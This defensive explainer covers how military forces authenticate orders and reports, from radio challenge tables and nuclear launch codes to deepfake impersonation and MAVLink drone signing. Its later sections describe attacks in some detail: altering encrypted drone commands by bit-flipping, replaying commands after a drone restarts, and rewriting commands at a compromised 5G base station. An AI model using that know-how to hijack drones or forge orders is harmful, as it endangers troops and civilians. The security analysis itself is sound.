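# Authenticating orders and intelligence in military command chains that use AI

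## What authentication proves and what it leaves open

In military communications, authentication means checking that a message comes from the sender it names. Armed forces need it because orders travel too far for recipients to recognise the commander's face or voice. The methods include passwords, spoken radio challenges, nuclear launch codes and, on modern networks, digital signatures. A sender creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. All these methods guard against an enemy who gains access to the channel and poses as a friendly sender.

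In a command chain, a headquarters sends orders down to the units under it, and those units send up intelligence and reports of their positions, sightings, losses and fuel. An AI decision aid is software that gathers and analyses data and offers commanders assessments, targets or courses of action. It takes in both orders and reports, often along with outside material such as news, social media and commercial satellite pictures. Its output goes to the people who write the next orders, so a false report can lead them to issue a genuine order based on false information.

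### Five questions to ask of any message

Suppose a battalion receives this message: "Withdraw to the river by 0600. Enemy armour has crossed to your north." The staff want to know five things about it.

Authentication establishes who sent a message. A message has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was sent. Changing 0600 to 0900 would be enough to ruin an order that depends on timing. A message is fresh if it is not a recording of an earlier one. An enemy who cannot forge an order can sometimes record a real one and send it again at a time that suits him, which is called replay.

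The fourth question is about authority, the sender's right to give this order to this recipient. A supply officer at division headquarters may be a genuine sender using an authorised radio, but still cannot order a battalion to withdraw. The last question is about veracity, whether what the message says about the world is true. An order itself is neither true nor false, but most orders rest on statements of fact, and this one rests on the claim about enemy armour. If that claim is wrong, the order is a mistake even though it is genuine.

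A good answer to one question can go with a bad answer to another.

| What the recipient has established | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|
| Authentication: the named sender sent it | The sender is mistaken, or has no right to give the order |
| Integrity: nobody has changed the text | The text is last week's |
| Freshness: the message is new | An impostor wrote it a minute ago |
| Authority: the named commander may give this order | Somebody else sent it in the commander's name |
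| Veracity: the facts are right | An enemy supplied them, to win trust for a later lie |
| Encryption alone: outsiders cannot read it | Any of the above |

The last row concerns encryption, which hides a message's content from anyone without the key but gives only limited evidence of who sent it or when. If a message decrypts into sensible text, the recipient has some evidence that the writer held the key. But the stations on a radio net often share one key, so the writer could be any of them, or an enemy who has captured a radio. An enemy can also record an encrypted order and retransmit it without being able to read it. Unless something in the message or the protocol marks its time, the retransmitted order will decrypt as well as the original.

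Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from altering a message. Many ciphers combine each bit of the text with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. If the message has a fixed format, an attacker who knows where the grid reference is can change it without knowing the key. To detect forgery or alteration, designers add a message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and a shared secret key. Neither encryption nor the code shows whether the information in the message is correct.

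That last gap can arise without an enemy's involvement. In two American false alarms in the 1970s, genuine channels carried false content by accident.

### The broadcast alert of 20 February 1971

The United States introduced the Emergency Broadcast System in 1963 to warn the public of an emergency such as a nuclear attack and to put the President on the air at five minutes' notice. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1971) explained that the system was to go into operation only on the President's direct order. About 2,800 stations had permission to keep transmitting in an emergency, and all others had to shut down. A warning centre at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado could break into the teletype circuits of the news agencies Associated Press and United Press International and print an alert in newsrooms across the country. Each station received a sealed envelope every three months with code words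 for every day, so that it could tell a real alert from a false one.

At 9:33 a.m. Eastern time on 20 February 1971, the centre was due to send its weekly test. W. S. Eberhart, a civilian clerk with fifteen years in the job, fed the wrong paper tape into the machine. Newsrooms instead received an order in the President's name to stop normal broadcasting, with the authenticator "hatefulness".

Flawn Williams, who was on duty at a small Chicago television station, recalls that his hands shook as he opened the red envelope. It listed two words for the day, "hatefulness" to start an alert and another to end it. The station could not find the announcement it was supposed to broadcast, so the staff switched off the transmitter. *False Nuclear Alert Message* (Hoffbeck, 2020) recounts that people looked up at the sky in Minot, North Dakota, fifteen miles from an Air Force base that residents took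 for a likely target.

The alert had come from the real warning centre over the real circuit, unaltered and with that day's code word. But the President had not authorised it, and there was no emergency. The code word could not reveal either problem. It proved that the message came from someone with access to the live tape, which Eberhart had.

The code then made the error harder to correct, because the first corrections, unlike the false alert, were not authenticated. Seventeen minutes after the alert, Associated Press reported that the Air Force had put on the wrong tape, and the warning centre sent a cancellation. Neither message contained the word for ending an alert. A later retraction carried "hatefulness" again, and by then, Williams says, he and his colleagues half suspected that an enemy had taken over the news wires. The correct word, "impish", arrived about forty minutes after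 the alert.

The damage was limited partly because many stations had other ways to check the alert. Major stations in Washington had a special line to the White House, and no message came over it. A New York station noticed that the alarm bells that should accompany a real alert had not rung, and another saw that its network was sending no emergency reports. A third reasoned that there was no international crisis and that the message looked incomplete. The Chicago station responsible for alerting the others began the emergency broadcast but stopped when United Press International reported the mistake.

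The other thing was disbelief. The alert had come at test time, and most stations assumed it was an error or never saw the message. Fewer than half checked whether it was authentic, by Williams's account, and fewer than one in ten went off the air. This was more luck than good judgment, because stations that ignored this alert would probably have ignored a real one. Senator John Stennis complained that the tests had become so routine that stations no longer gave a possibly catastrophic message the attention it needed, and Williams had wondered on the day whether an attacker might choose the hour of the test for that reason.

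At first the centre only moved the live tape to a desk drawer, five feet from the transmitter according to Hoffbeck. The manual of March 1974, in the file that opens with Cronin's *Documents Requested on the Emergency Broadcast System* (1976), went further. It required the White House communications officer and the originating centre to authenticate the President's order to each other by challenge and reply. The teletype message then stopped automatically so that a person could double-check it before the activation order went out, and the news agencies had to wait for confirmation over a separate telephone network before passing it on. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *EBS Activation and Termination Procedures*, an operators' checklist, includes a line in the transmission itself reminding the operator to check the tape. The new steps supplemented the code words, which could not show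 whether anyone had given the order or whether the operator meant to send it.

### The missile warning of 9 November 1979

The second case concerns a report going up the chain. In 1979 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, collected satellite and radar data at Cheyenne Mountain, processed it and sent warnings to other command posts. On 9 November its displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

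According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), software simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow crossed into the live warning display. The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that persists but that the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, also blamed test data that had entered the working system.

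The warning was authentic in every ordinary sense to the officers who received it. NORAD had just sent it over its own lines, and NORAD was responsible for sending such warnings. Only the content was false, and no check on the sender or the circuit could have shown that.

Data that arrived by a second route showed that the alert was false. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the system used two kinds of sensor that depend on different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars track the missile itself. The satellites and one of the radar systems also sent their data directly to all four major command posts, so duty officers could compare it with the version NORAD had processed.

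Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that officials at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon noticed anomalies in the missile warning within sixty seconds (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. A conference of senior officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

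In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the President on board. No nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. The officers never called the next level of conference, which would have brought in Carter. GAO reports that NORAD afterwards got a separate $16 million test facility so that nobody would again test software on the live system. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the incident but had not received the money.

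Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole, because redundant warning paths and human judgment had caught the error before it spread. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thought the officials were too easily satisfied, because the same false warning might have turned out worse during a crisis or a real Soviet missile test. After two more false alarms in June 1980, Hart and Goldwater worried about the opposite mistake, that controllers who had been good at recognising bad data might not recognise a real attack that arrived just after it.

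An authentication code protects a message only from the point at which the sender computes it, as the June 1980 alarms illustrate. To keep its lines open, NORAD continually sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began to replace some zeros with twos. The command posts received reports of missiles, but NORAD didn't see them because it had no display of its own outgoing messages. If NORAD had added an authentication code after the messages passed through the chip, the corrupted messages would still have passed verification.

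In both years, the officers avoided a mistake because they had data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. A decision aid that received only NORAD's processed picture would have had nothing to compare it with, however carefully it verified the source. Adding more feeds would not have helped if they all drew on that picture.

### Four items for one brigade

A brigade today may have to judge messages of very different kinds at once. Imagine one whose staff use a decision aid to plan a move. Within a few minutes the aid receives four items:

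- an order from division headquarters, with a digital signature, to move across a river before dawn;
- a report from one of the brigade's drones, giving its own position near the crossing;
- a video on social media, from an account that nobody on the staff knows, which shows the bridge on the brigade's route destroyed;
- an intelligence summary from an allied army, which describes the enemy on the far bank without naming its sources.

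The aid combines the items into one picture of the river and proposes a route and a time. The staff can ask the five questions about each item, but only the order is signed, and its signature does not authenticate the other items. The brigade needs to know whether the bridge is standing as much as it needs to know whether the order is real. If the staff wrongly dismiss the video, the column arrives in the dark at a river it cannot cross, but if they wrongly believe it, the brigade may miss a move that the rest of the division is counting on.

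## How people check that an order is genuine

Software can verify the digital signature on the brigade's order to cross the river. Before radios could carry signatures, an operator who heard an order by voice had to check that the speaker was on his own side. Armies taught operators to do this using only a sheet of printed letters, and nuclear launch orders go through a more elaborate version of the same check.

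### Challenge and reply

Every station on a radio net holds the same secret table. Suppose a headquarters calls a company with an order. The headquarters operator says he is prepared to authenticate, and the company's operator, whose station was called, makes the first challenge by reading out two letters picked at random. The headquarters operator finds the first letter in the left-hand column, moves along that row to the second letter and reads back the letter printed below it. *Authentication Table*, a page from a US Army communications course, gives India as the reply to "Charlie Xray" and Kilo as the reply to "Delta Lima". This table fragment fits both examples, but its other letters are made up.

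| Row | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | Q | X | B | L | F |
| *reply* | T | I | W | E | N |
| **D** | L | A | X | R | J |
| *reply* | K | S | O | C | U |

The company's operator looks up the same entry and compares it with the reply. If the reply is wrong or takes more than 15 seconds, he challenges again with a new pair of letters.

The rule that the station being called challenges first makes it harder for an impostor to get the answer from someone who has the table. If callers could challenge first, he could call another friendly station, read out the challenge he had just received and pass on its reply. Under the rule, that station would challenge him first, and he could not answer. The time limit leaves him little chance to try anything else, such as searching his notes of earlier exchanges.

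An impostor can still guess the reply. If all 26 letters are equally likely, he has a 1 in 26 chance (3.8 per cent) of guessing a one-letter reply, and the second challenge after a wrong answer raises that to 7.5 per cent. A two-letter reply has 676 possible values, so a single guess succeeds about 0.15 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success in *n* guesses is 1 − (25/26)ⁿ for a one-letter reply, which passes one half at the 18th guess, compared with the 469th for a two-letter reply.

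An enemy can also learn answers by eavesdropping. A table of this kind has at most 676 different challenges, so an enemy who has recorded the answers to 50 of them can answer about 7 per cent of new challenges with certainty. Units therefore have to replace their tables regularly.

A correct reply shows that somebody at the other end has the current table, but it does not depend on the words of the order. The answer to "Charlie Xray" is India whether the order is to advance or to withdraw, so an enemy could let two genuine stations authenticate each other and then break in with his own message. Message authentication codes protect against this because they depend on the text.

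Challenge and reply also requires both stations to transmit, so it can't be used with a station under radio silence. Operators use transmission authentication instead. Each station has a list of two-letter groups in numbered columns. The sender reads out the next unused group just before the end of the message, for example "Authentication is Hotel Foxtrot". Every station that hears it crosses the group out, and operators treat any later message that uses it as an attempted intrusion. This doesn't protect a station that was out of range of the original message from a replay, because its list would still show Hotel Foxtrot as unused.

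### When operators have to authenticate

The US Army's field manual FM 24-33, in the chapter *Preventive Electronic Counter-Countermeasures Techniques*, requires authentication on radios without voice encryption. Operators must authenticate when they:

- suspect that the enemy is on the net;
- receive a challenge, unless answering would break listening silence;
- give directions or orders that affect the tactical situation, such as to move, shift fire or change frequency;
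- report enemy contact or give early warning, even in code;
- tell a station to go silent or to break silence (by transmission authentication);
- transmit to a station under listening silence (by transmission authentication);
- cancel a message and the other station cannot recognise them;
- transmit for the first time or after a long gap;
- send a classified message in clear, with permission (by transmission authentication);
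- get no answer and have to send a message blind (by transmission authentication).

Orders that change the tactical situation are on the list because the recipient acts on them at once and may not be able to undo the result. A false report about rations wastes time, but a false order to shift fire puts shells in the wrong place within minutes. A false order to change frequency can take a unit off the net, so nobody can send it a correction.

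Operators are most likely to skip the procedure in combat, when they most need it. Traffic is heavy, signals are weak and units are moving, so stations are harder to recognise and people drop the formalities to save time.

### False calls in Vietnam

Imitative deception means entering an enemy's communications while posing as one of its own stations. *Counterinsurgency Lessons Learned No. 64*, which the US command in Vietnam circulated in September 1967, collects cases of this. The Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army had units across the country listening to allied radio, often on captured, stolen or illegally bought American sets. One unit claimed to have intercepted 7,745 of the 7,793 messages sent in its area in one month. The Viet Cong and North Vietnamese learned call signs and procedures by listening, and the US command believed they spent hours studying particular people's voices.

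On 26 March 1967 a convoy in Ninh Thuan province requested an airstrike on a suspected enemy position. Someone broke into the radio net, claimed to be the local district chief and warned that friendly troops were in the area. The allies cancelled the strike, and the enemy ambushed the convoy. Nobody had asked the caller to authenticate, and the real district chief had not made the call.

The caller's lie was well chosen because cancelling looked like the safe decision. A pilot who doubts an order to attack can hold back while somebody checks it, but if he ignores a warning about friendly troops because he doubts it, he may kill them. Broadcasters faced a similar choice when they received unauthenticated corrections to the 1971 alert.

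The previous December, a South Vietnamese patrol had received a radio order to move to a set of coordinates. The caller used the proper call signs and nobody challenged him, but the patrol leader became suspicious and sent a runner back to the compound. No one there had given the order, and the command concluded that someone was probably trying to lure the patrol into an ambush. Sending a runner exposed the false order because the caller could not interfere with a conversation inside the compound.

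Another impostor wanted information. An operator with the call sign LITTLE JOE ALFA heard from a station calling itself LIMELIGHT, which asked for a communications check and the departure time of the next morning's helicopters. He answered 0730. He later found that this was the wrong time and called LIMELIGHT to correct it, but the operator there told him that nobody had used the transmitter all night. The false LIMELIGHT called again two days later with more questions, and could not authenticate when LITTLE JOE ALFA asked it to.

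In January 1967 an enemy caller rang all the guard bunkers at Camp Holloway, near Pleiku, said that hot food was on its way and asked how many bunkers there were and how many men were in each. The guards thought he sounded exactly like Vega, the commander of the relief. One guard had begun to answer when another told him to stop, because Vega would already know. The caller hung up. The real Vega had not called. At a different bunker, where the guard did answer some questions, a later check found a tap on the line.

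Someone else at Holloway twice impersonated a sergeant from post headquarters, asking for the perimeter lights to be turned off and for a man to stand on top of each bunker. He answered questions naturally. The trick failed both times because somebody told the duty officer.

The command concluded that authentication was "by far" the most effective single defence and that sound communications security could have defeated every attempt it described. Its cases support this only in part. Nobody asked for authentication in the airstrike case, or in January 1964, when a false call guided a helicopter into a landing zone where it took 25 hits. But a challenge exposed an impostor in only one case, the second LIMELIGHT call. A Navy patrol ship also tried to challenge an unknown aircraft station, which stopped responding. Other deceptions failed because of a runner, a question that the real person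 would not have needed to ask, or luck. Near Di Linh, for example, an adviser happened to overhear a false request to shift artillery fire, checked the coordinates and found that they were his own position.

The command also admitted that it did not know how many deceptions had succeeded. The collection could include only those that somebody had noticed, and the best ones may have left no sign. The collection therefore shows how the enemy operated and which checks sometimes caught him, but not how often authentication failed.

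### From the President to the launch crew

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, and Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, describe how the order travels:

1. The President contacts the military command centre in the Pentagon. A duty officer reads out a sequence of letters, and the President opens a card known as the "biscuit" and gives the matching response.
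2. The centre turns the order into an emergency action message, an encrypted text reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute.
3. The launch crews receive the message within seconds. They open a locked safe, take out a card from the sealed authenticator system and compare its codes with those in the message.
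4. In an underground launch centre, two officers must agree that the order is valid. They unlock the missiles and, at the set time, turn their keys together. On a submarine the captain and the executive officer take the firing key from another safe, and a launch reportedly needs four people.

The first step is challenge and reply, in which the called station makes the challenge. In the third step, the crew cannot question the sender, so the message itself has to contain proof that it is genuine, as in transmission authentication. The comparison codes stay sealed until they are needed, so an insider who has not opened the safe can't copy them into a forged order.

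The two-person rule guards against a different danger, an officer who wants to launch without orders. Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) describes how each of the two officers decoded the message and confirmed it with the other. They had to turn their keys simultaneously, so that one man could not overpower his partner and then turn both. Both officers carried sidearms. At squadron level, five crews share control of fifty missiles, and each crew's key turn counts as a vote. A launch takes two votes, so one crew cannot launch alone, but two crews can launch even if the other three refuse.

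If the codes match, the crew knows that the message came from someone with access to the current launch codes. *USAF, Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015) describes the purpose of the procedures as ensuring that an order is "valid and authentic". But the crew relies on the duty officer in the Pentagon to have authenticated the President.

Blair and colleagues argue that this link could weaken after a first, limited strike. A President about to lose contact might release codes for follow-up strikes along with the first order, or even a universal code for every missile. The command centre and the crews would then hold working codes, so later orders would need no new proof of the President's identity. If the President changed his mind, the weapons could still be launched without authorisation until new codes arrived. Delivering new codes often takes a day for a missile base and can take weeks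 for a submarine at sea. In terms of the five questions, the codes would still authenticate an order after the authority behind it had lapsed.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a missile launch officer. He was satisfied with the checks on the crews, but it bothered him that the course covered no checks on the person who gives the order. After a class that touched on pre-emptive strikes, he asked the instructor about this. The instructor told him to put the question in writing.

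Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to place blind faith in one man's judgment, health and personality. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, writing in Slate (2011), summed up Hering's question as "Who authenticates the authenticator?" Hering recalls on Radiolab that the Air Force removed him from training about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know. After a long appeal, it discharged him.

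No additional code could fix this problem, though that wording suggests one might. A President who is drunk, deluded or badly informed can still read the codes from the biscuit, and the order would pass every test for authentication, integrity and freshness. In most circumstances it would also pass the test of authority, since the President needs nobody's agreement. Hering wanted to know whether an order was lawful and sane, which nobody can judge without knowing why the President gave it.

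The launch crew is in the worst position to judge an order. Knight-Boyle writes that launch officers get almost no context and presume that an order from the chain of command is legal. The people who could ask questions are the senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that he would ask what was going on if an order came without a crisis, and that officers must refuse an illegal order. He thought it implausible, though theoretically possible, that they would carry one out.

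In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was reportedly so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The instruction had doubtful authority, because officers had no duty to follow it over an order from the President.

More recent proposals would make the check formal. The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman suggested that, except under enemy attack, the Defense Secretary certify that the order is valid and the Attorney General certify that it is legal. Knight-Boyle objects that officials would then have to argue about whether the exception applied, and that unelected people would hold an effective veto. Delay is also a problem, because a President facing incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide. Answering Hering's question requires somebody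 with the authority and the time to say no, but the system's designers wanted speed.

### Forged orders by text, video and voice

Many important instructions reach people who, unlike launch crews, have no codes to check them against. On 21 September 2017, with tension high after a North Korean nuclear test, American service members and relatives in South Korea received text and Facebook messages announcing a real evacuation of military families and non-essential civilian staff. The text was labelled "USFK Official Alert", but US Forces Korea (USFK), the American command there, had not sent any of the messages.

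A spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2017) that a "handful" of people had received the messages, although the military could not count them accurately, and that word of the hoax spread within an hour. Nobody reported having acted on it. The command told families to confirm any evacuation message with their service member and their unit's evacuation representative (Army Times, 2017), and the military opened an investigation (Yang, 2017, *U.S. army probes fake evacuation orders sent to U.S. military*). Hayes (2018), in *US Forces Korea*, noted the concern that North Korea might take an evacuation of American families as a sign of a coming attack, so a forged order could also have misled North Korea, even though it never received the order.

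On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a false message from President Volodymyr Zelensky on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. It urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that he had fled Kyiv. A fake video of him giving a similar message appeared the same day. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the video had poor picture and sound, and Ukrainians ridiculed it. Zelensky quickly filmed a denial.

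John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the fake video of Zelensky surrendering had failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply quickly. Neither condition is certain to hold again. If a fake is convincing, a video denial is no better proof than the fake itself. Even in 2022, some Russian commenters suggested that Zelensky had posted the surrender himself and then changed his mind. A leader who is in the air or cut off from communications cannot reply at all.

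Voices have since become easy to copy. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, and that a clone could sound "nearly identical" to the real person. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces the activity to at least 2023. In June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio* (2025), the likely aim was to gain access to information or accounts.

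Live video can also be faked. Beltran (2026) reported in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* that a fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and helped to take US$3.8 million from the person on the other end. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported a warning from Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), Bradley acknowledged that his own headquarters had encountered AI hoaxes.

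### What still works when a voice proves nothing

The guards at Camp Holloway could not tell a false Vega from the real one by ear in 1967, so recognising a voice was a poor check long before AI. Imitating a voice is now easier, because people using cloning software don't need the good English or hours of practice that the Viet Cong's mimics did.

A printed table still works, because even a perfect copy of a commander's voice does not reveal the correct reply to "Charlie Xray". Automation makes guessing more of a threat, since a program that calls eighteen posts at once has an even chance of guessing at least one one-letter reply correctly. Using two-letter replies and requiring operators to report every wrong answer would reduce this threat. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word. This is simpler but weaker, because anyone who hears the word can reuse it, whereas a table gives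 a different answer to each new challenge.

The modern equivalent of the runner is a call back. The FBI tells people to find the supposed caller's number themselves and ring it, ignoring any number in the message. The families in Korea got similar advice, which was to ask somebody they already knew. These checks work only if the attacker can't reach the second route, which is now harder to ensure. In March, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) warned that Russian intelligence had got into thousands of individual messaging accounts without breaking the apps' encryption. An intruder can read the victim's messages and send new ones from the real account, so a reply through the same app goes to the impostor. Their June update, *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications*, listed military personnel among the continuing targets.

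Stolen messages also weaken the test that exposed the false Vega, which was to ask something only the real person would know. That works against a stranger, but an intruder with months of someone's correspondence may know the answer. A second listener helps less than it seems if both people hear the same call. The two-person rule stops one officer from acting alone, but it doesn't protect against a forgery that convinces both, so launch crews also compare codes.

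The patrol leader had time to wait for his runner, but the pilots over Ninh Thuan probably could not have waited for someone to drive to the district chief. The table was their only practical check, and it had to be in use before the false call came.

All of these procedures verify who sent a message, not whether its contents are true. The Russian command reportedly removed a regimental commander in December 2026 for submitting AI-altered videos as proof of advances that never happened, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*. Calling the regiment back would not have exposed the false report, because the real commander would have confirmed it.

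## Cryptographic authentication of data links and drone commands

A drone may receive several commands a second, too many for a person to authenticate by issuing challenges from a printed table. Machines instead authenticate them by computing message authentication codes or digital signatures.

### Changing an encrypted command without reading it

Encryption alone doesn't protect a command from alteration. Suppose a control station orders a drone to fly at 800 metres. The station writes the digit 8 in binary, as 1000, and combines each bit with one bit of a secret stream, giving 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The drone has the same stream and repeats the step to recover the digit.

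| Step | Bits | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| The station's order | 1000 | 8 |
| Secret stream | 0110 | |
| Encrypted bits on the air | 1110 | |
| The same bits after an attacker flips the first | 0110 | |
| What the drone decrypts | 0000 | 0 |

The drone now has a well-formed order to fly at 000 metres. The attacker only needed to know the digit's position in the message, and many protocols have a published layout. If he can guess the original digit, he can also choose its replacement.

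Many protocols add a checksum, a number computed from the message to detect errors caused by radio noise. It doesn't prevent deliberate changes, because computing it requires no secret key. With the common types, an attacker who flips a bit of the message can work out which bits of the checksum to flip, even when both are encrypted.

### Tags, counters and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) closes this gap. The sender computes a tag:

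tag = MAC(key, message, counter)

A timestamp can take the place of the counter. The sender transmits the message, the counter and the tag, and the receiver then works through these steps:

1. Find the key for the sender or link that the message names.
2. Compute the tag again from the message and counter as received, and discard the message if the two tags differ.
3. Discard the message if its counter is no higher than the last one accepted from that sender, or if its timestamp is too old.
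4. Check that this sender may give this command.
5. Store the new counter and act.

The receiver must verify the tag before it stores the counter. Otherwise an attacker could send one forged message with a very high counter, and the receiver would reject every later genuine message as old.

A message counter needs no clock, but it only lets the receiver check that a message is newer than the last one it accepted. An enemy who jams the receiver while recording an order can deliver that order an hour later if the receiver has accepted nothing newer. A timestamp limits the delay but requires both ends to agree on the time.

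If twenty radios share a key, a correct authentication tag shows only that one of the twenty made it. Shelby (2026), in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, makes this point about Meshtastic, a civilian mesh radio system in which a joining device proves only that it knows the channel's key, not its identity. A digital signature identifies one sender. Receivers use the sender's public key, which lets them check signatures but not make them, so an enemy who captures a receiver can't use it to sign orders as headquarters. A signature can also settle a later dispute about who gave an order, which a shared-key tag can't do because the recipient could have made it himself.

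### Link 16

Link 16 is a tactical data link that American and allied forces use to exchange aircraft tracks, unit positions, mission assignments and weapons orders. According to MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability*, more than 60 countries have adopted or are adopting it. A forged message could put a false aircraft on many displays at once.

Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a guide cleared for public release, describes how the link works. The link divides each second into 128 time slots, and the network plan assigns each unit slots for transmitting and listening. Within a slot, the transmitter jumps between 51 frequencies, changing every 13 microseconds. Units synchronize their clocks to one designated terminal, which broadcasts an entry message every 12 seconds.

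Each terminal uses a message key and a transmission key, although a network may use the same key for both. The message key encrypts the data. The transmission key, together with the slot number and net number, determines the pattern of frequency jumps. It also controls small variations in timing and the artificial noise the terminal mixes into the signal.

An enemy without the transmission key doesn't know which frequency comes next, so he has trouble following, jamming or imitating the signal. The frequency pattern depends on the time slot, so a recording replayed later should follow the wrong pattern. Without the message key, he can't read the traffic or compose a message that decrypts into anything meaningful.

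It is unclear from public sources whether each message also carries a MAC. The guide's section on communications security covers encryption and frequency hopping and mentions neither a MAC nor a signature, but it is only an overview, so either may exist. It is also unclear whether a receiver can verify which member of a net sent a message. Units regularly report their identity and position. If all members share the same keys, a member or an enemy with a captured terminal might be able to send a report under a false identity, unless an unpublished check prevents it.

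### Signing in MAVLink 2

The details are public for MAVLink, the protocol that the open-source autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 use to exchange commands and flight data with a control station. Version 2 offers what its developers call message signing, which this report calls a MAC because both ends hold the same 32-byte key.

Under MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the protocol's specification, the sender joins several items end to end and computes:

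tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp)

SHA-256 is a public function that turns an input of any practical length into 256 bits. The timestamp counts 10-microsecond steps since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message on a link. The sender adds 13 bytes in all, with one for the link number, six for the timestamp and six for the tag.

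Shelby calls MAVLink's calculation HMAC-SHA256, which applies the hash twice, and ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* refers to SHA-512, but neither matches the specification. The difference between HMAC and a single SHA-256 hash matters because SHA-256 processes its input in blocks, and its full output is also its internal state after the last block. If a protocol puts the key first and transmits the whole output, an attacker can resume the calculation from that output and make a valid tag for a longer message without knowing the key. HMAC's second pass prevents this. MAVLink transmits only 48 of the 256 bits, so an attacker lacks the other 208 needed to resume.

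A shorter tag is easier to guess, but a 48-bit tag still has about 281 trillion possible values. An attacker who sends 1,000 guesses a second for a day makes 86.4 million attempts and has a chance of about 3 in 10 million of getting one accepted. At that rate, the attacker would need about 6,200 years for a 50% chance.

An attacker may do better by guessing the key, because the specification allows an operator to make one from a typed password. If the operator does this, an attacker who has recorded a signed message can try passwords on his own computer, where nothing limits the number of attempts. A randomly generated key removes this weakness.

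The receiver discards a signed message if its tag is wrong, or if its timestamp is older than the last one from the same stream or more than a minute behind the receiver's own time. Only a correctly signed message may move that time forward.

In practice, message signing is often switched off. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists it as disabled by default, and a drone without a key accepts every message. *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a vulnerability notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates this as critical. Anyone who can reach an unsigned system's interface can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone's computer.

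Even with signing on, PX4 accepts three types of unsigned message: radio status reports, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. It does so because they affect safety and may come from equipment that can't sign. As with the false call over Ninh Thuan, an unauthenticated warning is accepted because ignoring a real one could be fatal.

Restarting a drone can also weaken its protection against replay. PX4 saves the current time when somebody installs a key or shuts the drone down properly, but most operators pull out the battery instead, so the saved time may be months old at the next start. Until the drone gets the correct time from satellites or a newer signed message, it may accept commands that an enemy recorded on an earlier flight. Jamming satellite navigation could prolong that period.

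### Commands rewritten on a healthy connection

Operators increasingly control distant drones over 5G mobile networks. The networks' own encryption protects the radio link only as far as the base station, which decrypts each packet before passing it on. Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when an attacker controls a base station that the rest of the network still trusts.

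They built a 5G network in software, with simulated radios and scripts standing in for the drone and the control station. The control station's commands passed through the compromised base station, where a program picked out MAVLink navigation commands and replaced the destination with one the attacker chose. The drone followed the altered commands. The session looked ordinary from the operator's end because the connection never dropped and the attacker had not broken any radio key.

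The researchers first tried encrypting the next link, from the base station into the core of the network. This made no difference, because the attacker changed each command before that encryption began. MAVLink signing worked, because the tag travels with the command from the control station to the drone and the base station doesn't have the key. The drone rejected the altered commands and accepted the genuine ones.

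Signing barely delayed commands, which took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive with or without it in three five-minute runs per condition. But when the researchers set the control station's clock back to 1 January 2020, the drone refused the station's genuine commands as out of date. A unit that uses signing therefore has to keep its clocks accurate, or its drones can reject its commands.

The study supports signing as a defence against tampering in transit. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already taken over a base station, so the study doesn't show how easy that would be. They also used scripts instead of a real autopilot.

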